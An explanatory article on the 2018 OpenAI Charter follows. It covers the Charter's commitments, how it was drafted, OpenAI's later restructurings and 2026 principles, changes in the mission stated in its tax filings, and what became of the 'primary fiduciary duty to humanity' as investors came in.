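# The 2018 OpenAI Charter: its principles and how OpenAI later read and applied them

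## What does the OpenAI Charter say, and why was it written?

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of about 400 words on how OpenAI would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI published it in April 2018, while still a nonprofit research laboratory with no commercial products. OpenAI has since become a large business, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a newer list of principles in April 2026, but the Charter is still on the company's website.

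The Next Web (2020), summarizing Karen Hao's report in MIT Technology Review, said that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, and that Greg Brockman, a co-founder and then the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture". The 2018 Charter is a different document from the certificate of incorporation that created OpenAI as a Delaware corporation in 2015. Lawyers often call a corporation's founding legal document its charter, and The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* uses the word that way for OpenAI's certificate.

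### The mission and the definition of AGI

The Charter opens by saying that the timeline to AGI is uncertain and pledging that OpenAI will act in humanity's best interests throughout AGI's development. It then states OpenAI's mission and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so.

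The definition is economic and depends on whether a system can do most work better than people, largely on its own. It doesn't mention consciousness, understanding, or whether a machine thinks as people do. In 2015 OpenAI had instead talked of "human-level AI" and of machines reaching human performance on nearly every intellectual task. The Charter sets a higher standard by requiring systems to outperform people rather than match them, but it applies that standard to only "most" work.

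In the Charter's definition of AGI, OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, whether physical labor counts, or which humans set the standard, and it appointed nobody to decide when a system had qualified. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from the company's early days that every employee would define AGI differently. OpenAI (2025) still used the Charter's definition, and cited the Charter for it, when it wrote to California's attorney general to defend its restructuring plans.

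### The four headings

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit, and company directors ordinarily owe one to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources", and promises to work diligently to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

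Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing the research required to make AGI safe and to pushing other AI developers to adopt it. It also commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, because it fears a race late in AGI's development that leaves nobody time for precautions. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives one possible trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

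Under "Technical leadership," however, OpenAI argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expects AI to change society before AGI arrives, and says it will strive to lead in the areas closest to its mission and expertise.

Finally, under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI. In 2018 this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

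### Promises, forecasts and beliefs

Much of the later argument about the Charter depends on its verbs. Under the Charter's headings, OpenAI uses some form of "commit" four times, in passages about AGI's deployment and harmful uses, safety research, assisting another project instead of competing with it, and public goods. It makes other promises with "will", such as those about conflicts of interest and cooperation. Readers can check all of these promises against OpenAI's conduct.

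In the sentences about money and publishing, by contrast, OpenAI only "anticipates" and "expects", so it would break no promise if these forecasts proved wrong. Still, anyone who read the Charter in 2018 could see that OpenAI meant to raise large sums and might withhold some of its research. The Charter gives safety and security as the reasons for publishing less, so it does not justify withholding research to protect sales.

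OpenAI does not use the word "commit" in the Charter's section on technical leadership. It states what it must do to be effective, what it believes and what it will strive for. But the preamble introduces all the sections with "we commit to the following principles", so somebody who wanted OpenAI to move faster could cite that line to argue for staying at the cutting edge as easily as a colleague could cite it to argue that OpenAI should stop competing with a rival. The text permits reading the technical leadership section as a commitment, but it seems better to read it as a statement of beliefs and aims, since nobody can commit to a forecast.

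Even the Charter's firm promises contain qualifiers. OpenAI will avoid helping to concentrate power "unduly", and its two-year example is only what a "typical" trigger "might" be. Still, *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, treats the Charter as plain evidence that OpenAI had placed its competitive and financial goals below its charitable purpose. That is a fair reading of the text alone, which does not contain the words "investor" or "shareholder".

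### From the founding to the Charter

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit whose goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever was its research director. The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Their backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

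In the version of that announcement on OpenAI's site today, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute on the day it came out, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". It is not clear who removed "safely", or when. But if the copy is faithful, OpenAI attached a safety condition to openness from its first day, which makes the Charter's warning about publishing less look like less of a reversal.

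OpenAI's mission changed in these years. In the 2016 and 2017 tax filings that Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI repeated its 2015 goal and said it wanted AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". An undated mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff (probably the second half of 2017, since Sutskever counted 55 that July), gives the mission as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The Charter dropped "evenly" and changed the mission from building AGI to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so OpenAI can count another group's success as its own.

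The biggest change between 2015 and 2018 was in how much money the founders thought they would need. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during Musk's lawsuit against it, they concluded from work in early 2017 on a system to play the video game Dota 2 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In an email of July 12, 2017, reproduced in the timeline, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Donations fell far short of the billions they expected to need, and Musk, one of the largest donors, gave about $38 million in all, according to the court's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in his lawsuit.

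The founders discussed a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. OpenAI says Musk demanded majority equity, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and has an interest in this version of events, but the emails it reproduces support the claim about control. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". That dispute may well have influenced the Charter's clause about concentrating power. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman and Brockman assured him that they would, though Brockman expressed doubts about this in his private notes that autumn.

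By January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he favored attaching it to his car company, Tesla. He left the board on February 20. In an earlier account of the break, OpenAI recalled him saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself.

Brockman's reply to Musk on January 31, three weeks before Musk left, is the closest thing to a first sketch of the Charter. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and listed what it would take to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". It should put more effort into safety and refuse to risk the world in a last-minute race. It should give governments unbiased policy advice, and researchers should see it as a provider of public goods. Nearly all of this has a counterpart in the Charter, which OpenAI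 published about ten weeks later. The Charter includes the duty to humanity but not the aim of remaining a nonprofit, and the word "nonprofit" does not appear in it. OpenAI could therefore change its corporate form later without amending the Charter.

When OpenAI's leaders wrote in the Charter that they anticipated needing substantial resources, they already had investors in mind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of March 25, 2018 from Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. She reported that Altman was working on a way for four or five large corporations to invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. Eight days later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, which he planned to release the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. A skeptic would say that OpenAI's leaders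 were preparing the public for a for-profit arm. They may instead have wanted to bind themselves before the money arrived, and the sentence about resources does go straight on to conflicts of interest. The emails do not show which motive they had, and they may have had both.

The draft differs from the published text in small ways. OpenAI changed "assiduously" to "diligently" and cut "creative" from the phrase "economically-valuable creative work" in the definition of AGI. A system that could write and design better than people but do little else might have met the draft's definition, but would fall well short of the published one.

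Who wrote the Charter remains uncertain. OpenAI names no authors and credits only "feedback from many people internal and external to OpenAI". Musk, who had left the board by then, was one outsider who certainly saw a draft. Tech Brew reported on a New Yorker investigation that drew on notes kept by Dario Amodei, then a safety lead at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic. According to the notes, he argued for a "merge and assist" clause, which evidently became the promise to stop competing and assist. The notes are his own account of his role, but they are the best evidence available on where any single clause came from.

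### OpenAI's corporate forms

The Charter has stayed in place while the organization behind it has taken three legal shapes.

- December 2015: nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners who can collect its profits, and it must spend its money on its stated purpose. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation described the corporation as "not organized for the private gain of any person".
- March 2019: capped-profit company. OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a set limit, 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. In its 2020 tax filing OpenAI quoted the partnership agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".
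- October 2025: public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026). The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It no longer has a claim to profits above a cap. In its place, as Not For Private Gain set out in a comparison of the old and new structures, the Foundation received a 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to acquire more stock) of unspecified value.

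## How do OpenAI's later statements of principle differ from the Charter?

OpenAI has published at least three broad statements of its aims since the Charter, one in 2023 and two in 2026. In the 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still relied on the Charter. It said it had tried to structure itself so that its incentives favored a good outcome, and cited as examples the Charter's clause about assisting other developers instead of racing them, the cap on investors' returns, and a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests.

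OpenAI was already moving away from the Charter's wording, though. In 2023 it defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning economically valuable work (it had returned to the Charter's definition by 2025). It also newly emphasized empowering people, widening access and releasing successive models so that society could adjust. Those ideas take up much of the next statement, published in April 2026, six months after the recapitalization removed the profit cap.

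### The five principles of 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) starts from a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold that power "in a decentralized way". Altman says OpenAI wants the second, restates its mission, and gives five principles.

The first is democratization. OpenAI will resist AI's potential to concentrate power, partly by giving everyone access and partly by ensuring that key decisions are made through democratic processes and not only by AI labs. Under empowerment, Altman promises users wide latitude but accepts a responsibility to minimize harm, from catastrophes down to "local harms". OpenAI would start cautiously and relax its limits as evidence came in. Universal prosperity means cheap, capable AI for everybody, which requires a great deal of infrastructure and may require governments to consider new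 economic models. Altman uses this principle to explain decisions that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue.

Resilience covers risks that no laboratory can handle alone. Altman's examples are models that make it easier to create a pathogen and models that are good at hacking, and he promises to spend significant OpenAI Foundation resources on defenses. He calls this an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt and OpenAI can learn from their use. Adaptability, the last principle, means that OpenAI will change its positions as it learns. For instance, it might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

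### Commitment by commitment

The table sets the mission and each of the Charter's promises and aims against the closest wording in the 2026 text.

| In the Charter | In 2026 | Closest wording in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Kept | The same mission, with no definition of AGI |
| Count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it | Omitted | None |
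| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Reworded | Put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible |
| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity | Reworded | A responsibility to build and deploy AI "in a way that minimizes harm" |
| Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | Reworded | Resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Omitted | None |
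| Minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | Omitted | None |
| Do the research required to make AGI safe | Reworded | "Continue to do great work on technical alignment" |
| Drive other developers to adopt safety research | Omitted | A general promise to work with other companies on risks |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | Omitted | An expectation of periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
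| Be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Omitted | "Advancing capabilities carefully" |
| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Reworded | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks |
| Provide public goods, including research | Omitted | Use models to help secure open-source software |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A generous reader could treat the line about other AGI efforts as a new version of the stop-and-assist commitment, although it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other developers until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems, "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a rival getting close to AGI first. But it is a forecast with no trigger, so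 someone who thinks OpenAI should step aside for a rival can still cite only the Charter.

The most important omissions concern money. In the Charter, OpenAI weighed humanity's interests against those of people with a stake in the company in two commitments, the fiduciary duty and the promise about conflicts of interest. Altman includes no equivalent of either in 2026, and when he writes about money, he mainly defends OpenAI's spending. He also leaves out the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, so he didn't drop only the parts that were inconvenient.

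The term "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter but only twice in the 2026 principles, which are more than twice as long. Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* relayed the two counts from Business Insider, and a recount of both texts confirms them. One of the two remaining uses is in the mission and the other is in the phrase about other AGI efforts. Altman also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI", so the counts overstate how far he has moved away from the subject.

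He may have dropped the term "AGI" on purpose. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews article, quotes a post from his personal blog earlier that month. In the post, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and argued that nobody should have the ring. The term was also losing its commercial importance. The day after the principles came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that a clause in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft appeared to have ended. Willison (2026) wrote that under this clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

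The wording also shifts from "commit" to "believe". The Charter uses "commit" five times, counting the preamble, and "believe" once. Altman uses "commit" once, in a closing line about "doing our part to make the future better than the past", and "believe" seven times. Many of his sentences are about what other people should do: society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", and governments "may need to consider new economic models". Nobody could check OpenAI's conduct against sentences like these, but people can check some of his promises, including the ones about the Foundation's resources and about being open when principles change.

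### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission on a public tax return every year. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the US tax authority can use that description to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. He extracted the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024, and the nine filings contain six versions.

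In its first filings OpenAI repeated the goal from its 2015 announcement and added that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It cut the part about open sharing in the filing for 2018, the year of the Charter. After small edits in 2020, it made a more important change in the filing for 2021. OpenAI had wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", but now its goal was to develop and deploy that technology itself. That fits poorly with the Charter, in which OpenAI was willing to count another group's success as its own. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to the goal.

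OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 described the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return, which Altman signed on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization, gave the mission in one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It dropped "safely", the phrase about financial return, and the aim of distributing benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The OpenAI Foundation uses the same short wording on its website today.

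Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, spotted the change. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he connects it with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. He said elsewhere that it signaled that OpenAI prioritized profits over safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes his warning that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

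The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence than it first seems. OpenAI used the word only in its filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Gioino reports, although all the earlier versions mentioned "safe AI technology". The new sentence is also the Charter's statement of the mission, which OpenAI had used publicly since 2018. Later in the 2024 return, OpenAI still writes of AI "that safely benefits humanity" when it explains why it formed the board's Safety and Security Committee.

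The other deletion, of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", seems more telling. The Charter has no equivalent phrase, so OpenAI gave up that assurance altogether when it adopted the Charter's sentence. It had kept the phrase since 2015, through the creation of the capped-profit company and every later edit, and removed it only after it had restructured and lifted the cap on profits. Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation for rephrasing its mission, which is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

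### Whether the new principles replaced the Charter

OpenAI has never said that its later statements of principle replaced the Charter. Altman doesn't mention the Charter in the 2026 principles. In late June 2026, two months after he published them, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with no notice of withdrawal, and OpenAI still introduced it there as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". However, OpenAI must keep publishing the Charter under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, so the Charter's presence online is weaker evidence that OpenAI still uses it.

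The principles OpenAI cites when it explains itself are better evidence. In its June 3 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says the five new principles guide its work and shape "how we build AI" as well as its dealings with governments. The agenda doesn't mention the Charter. In September, OpenAI's *Public policy* page listed the same five under the heading "Our principles".

On November 30, OpenAI published another statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman open it with a "core belief" that AI should maximize human empowerment and leave people in control. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, an idea that does not appear in the Charter. They also write that competition, from a commercial perspective, "helps prevent a concentration of power". In 2018, OpenAI said its worry about competition was that it would leave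 no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI has most likely stopped using the Charter as its working statement of principles without repealing any of it. That leaves the omitted commitments formally in place. OpenAI has given no rule for which text prevails where the two conflict.

### Criticism, and the case for an update

Much of the press saw the new principles as a retreat. Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI "quietly buries some of its oldest commitments" and competes hard against rivals it once promised to help. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct* found the principles too soft and flexible, with more room for OpenAI to maneuver. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, said that AGI, once the holy grail, had been "rhetorically defused" and suggested that the pledge against concentrated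 power might be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* raises a sharper objection. Altman offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people having access to it, but leaves out the possibility of a market with many competing providers. On his terms, OpenAI could stay a central supplier and still call the result decentralized. The objection is fair as far as democratization goes, because wide access to a product gives its users no say over the company that sells it. Altman does say that democratic processes should settle key decisions, but he names none that OpenAI would hand over.

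The defense of the change is that OpenAI had about 50 or 60 staff and no products when it wrote the Charter, and is now valued at more than $800 billion. A company of that size needs principles for things the Charter hardly covers, such as how much freedom to give users and what to do about everyday harms. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* similarly describes the change as a move from a laboratory racing toward one capability to a company deploying AI at scale.

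This explains well what Altman added and why AGI has a smaller place, but it doesn't explain what he left out. The critics have the better case on both omissions. Conflicts of interest tend to multiply as a company takes on investors and pays its staff in stock, so growth was a reason to strengthen the promise to minimize them. Growth also doesn't make a duty to humanity outdated.

Altman wrote that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He dated the post, so readers could see when this change happened, but he listed no differences from the Charter, and journalists had to compare the two texts to find them. He partly explained why the principles had changed, acknowledging that OpenAI is "a much larger force in the world" and describing how early worries about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had led the company to iterative deployment.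 But he gave no reason for leaving out the fiduciary duty, the promise on conflicts of interest or the stop-and-assist commitment.

OpenAI could answer that the promise covers only future changes. That is consistent with the wording, though it would be odd to exempt the biggest revision in eight years. OpenAI could also answer that nothing changed because the Charter still stands, but then it would have to accept that every commitment missing from the 2026 text still binds it, including the one to stop competing.

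## What became of the "primary fiduciary duty to humanity" as investors came in?

Altman left the duty to humanity out of the 2026 principles, but its practical meaning had been changing since 2019, when OpenAI first took money from investors. At first, OpenAI's contracts put the mission above investors' returns on every question. Since October 2025, the company's directors have had to put the mission first only on questions of safety and security.

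### The duty in law

*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) uses *Meinhard v. Salmon* to show how strictly courts can enforce a fiduciary duty. In that New York case, two men leased and developed a property together. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty, because the offer arose from their joint business and he should have let Meinhard share in it.

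Meinhard was one man who had a definite loss and could sue over it. Nobody can disclose a conflict of interest to humanity or ask for its consent, and people often want different things. A cheap and capable AI model might help millions of users while putting other people out of work. OpenAI could claim loyalty to humanity whether it released or withheld the model. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty this broad can bind anyone.

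That seems right for the phrase alone, but charity law has a workable equivalent. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically only a director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as supporting the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public".

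Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that every director had to act to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this testimony in its April letter to the attorneys general.

The duty to humanity had legal force as long as it meant the nonprofit directors' duty to their charity's purpose. It didn't automatically extend to a for-profit company with its own investors, so OpenAI needed contracts to extend it.

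### The 2019 terms for investors

When OpenAI created the capped-profit company in March 2019, it put the nonprofit's board in charge through a management company that the nonprofit wholly owned. Investors did not run the business. OpenAI (2019) announced that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This replaced the managers' duty to humanity, which nobody could consult, with a duty to a text that people could at least read and argue over.

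The partnership's paperwork opened with a notice in a large purple box. In it, OpenAI put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit. It also warned that the partnership might never make a profit, and that its managers could reinvest all of its cash in research without owing the investors anything. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a blunter warning from the agreement for a later subsidiary, in which Microsoft bought a minority stake. That agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

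OpenAI kept the notice after Microsoft invested $10 billion in the months following ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, it was on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covered a holding company in which employees had interests.

The notice protected OpenAI's managers more than it constrained them. An investor who had signed it would have had trouble suing OpenAI for delaying a profitable product, but investors had little reason to sue OpenAI for rushing one out. Pressure not to rush had to come from the nonprofit's directors, whose duty was to the mission, and from the attorneys general who could take those directors to court. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the contracts and the nonprofit's full control of management made the priority of the mission legally enforceable. Aprill and colleagues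 likewise thought OpenAI had built in double protection for its charitable purpose, but they warned that even the most careful structure was "for naught" unless the directors did their duty.

### The removal of Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

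Microsoft gave Altman and Brockman jobs, and within days 745 of about 770 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologized for his part in the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI reinstated him on November 22. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

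Toner wrote a week later that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". She denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In May 2024 she said Altman had kept things from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents for the board, in which they accused Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

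These accusations came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, to attack Altman's credibility under cross-examination. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The directors complained that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. Nothing above shows that they fired him for putting profit above humanity. Their complaint still concerned fiduciary duty, because directors with unreliable information can't judge whether a company is serving its purpose. Aprill and colleagues concluded that, if the reports of the conflict were correct, the directors had acted responsibly, whether or not they were right about Altman.

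The reversal shows more about the effect of outside money. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. It had limited what shareholders could demand, but it had also given its employees equity and come to depend on Microsoft. The chapter calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they aren't ordinary shareholders but have a large stake in future profits and can badly damage the company by leaving. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of an employee's interest normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Aprill and colleagues wrote that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from their stakes in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

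OpenAI rejects this reading. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money. They described the employees as people who had worked for years to advance the mission and sincerely backed Altman. The employees' letter alone doesn't prove motive, and many signatories may have had several. But the 2019 structure was weak whatever their motives, because neither the staff nor Microsoft owed a fiduciary duty to humanity, and together they could make the directors' decision unworkable.

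Directors loyal to the mission could also have had a good reason to give way. If nearly all the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have taken the work on AGI to a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have been left with legal control over very little.

OpenAI says the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever". It added five independent directors in the following months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. A law firm's review found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI did not publish a written report of the review. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the "effective control" of the business it was supposed to direct.

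### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI had also reserved AGI for humanity in its contract with Microsoft, which excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit could then have offered AGI at subsidized prices, handed control of it to a government, or decided not to sell it at all.

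The clause gave the Charter's loose definition of AGI great commercial importance. OpenAI would have gained by concluding that it had built AGI, and Microsoft by disputing it. The clause also protected the nonprofit at the point when the interests of humanity and investors would conflict most. Before AGI, Microsoft could earn money from OpenAI's models like any other commercial partner.

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the October 2025 recapitalization ended the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights and left the OpenAI Foundation with no special right to govern AGI. The Foundation had only its general powers to appoint and remove the company's directors and to approve safety decisions. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though it conceded that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the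 public.

In April 2026 the two companies removed what was left of the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. The talks began because OpenAI wanted to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

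The nonprofit had held the right to keep AGI out of investors' hands on the public's behalf, and neither the new license nor OpenAI's new freedom to use other cloud providers replaces it. The new terms do make OpenAI less dependent on one large investor, because the license is no longer exclusive and has an end date. The old clause might have proved useless anyway if the two companies could never agree that a system was AGI.

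### The fight over nonprofit control

By 2024 investors could make demands about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that the company would have to repay the money with 9% interest unless it changed its structure within two years. According to Ebrahim, investors wanted a more traditional company in which they could own shares without a cap on profits. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of that year to receive the full amount.

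Investors agreed in writing in 2019 that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. In 2024, new investors could demand their money back if OpenAI kept the structure that put that commitment into effect.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares in the new company but, according to Not For Private Gain, would have had no more power over it than any other minority shareholder.

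Opponents appealed to the courts and the attorneys general. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's case for permission to file a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. The Not For Private Gain letter, backed that month by law professors, nonprofit groups and former staff, asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to pursue it. It also argued that a board with that purpose should not give up control of a leading AI company for any amount of money, because control was worth more to the mission.

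On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed itself and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to its board's deliberations and to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit would appoint and remove the new company's directors and would have to consent to major steps such as a sale or a change of mission.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed Not For Private Gain's response, said in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that it was a mistake to see the announcement as a big shift. The response explains that directors appointed by the nonprofit have the same obligation to balance the mission against shareholders' interests as directors appointed by investors. If the nonprofit fired directors for favoring profit, their replacements would be bound by the same law and might feel obliged to favor profit too. Under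 the 2019 contracts, by contrast, the managers themselves had to put the mission first.

*Not For Private Gain* therefore asked the attorneys general to have OpenAI write that priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general secured it for one category of decisions.

### The duty since the recapitalization

OpenAI now has two boards with nearly the same members but different legal duties. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation owe their duties to the mission and to the public it is meant to benefit. Directors of OpenAI Group PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the mission.

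Delaware law gives directors great freedom in striking that balance. According to *Amoral Drift*, courts will generally not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what balancing requires. In practice, PBC directors would usually be safe from a lawsuit whether they favored the mission or profit.

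Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes an exception for "safety and security issues". On these, the PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". If OpenAI's safety staff wanted three more months to test a model that was ready for sale, the directors could consider whether the delay would help make AGI benefit humanity, but they could not count the lost revenue against it. When setting the model's price, they could weigh revenue as any other company would.

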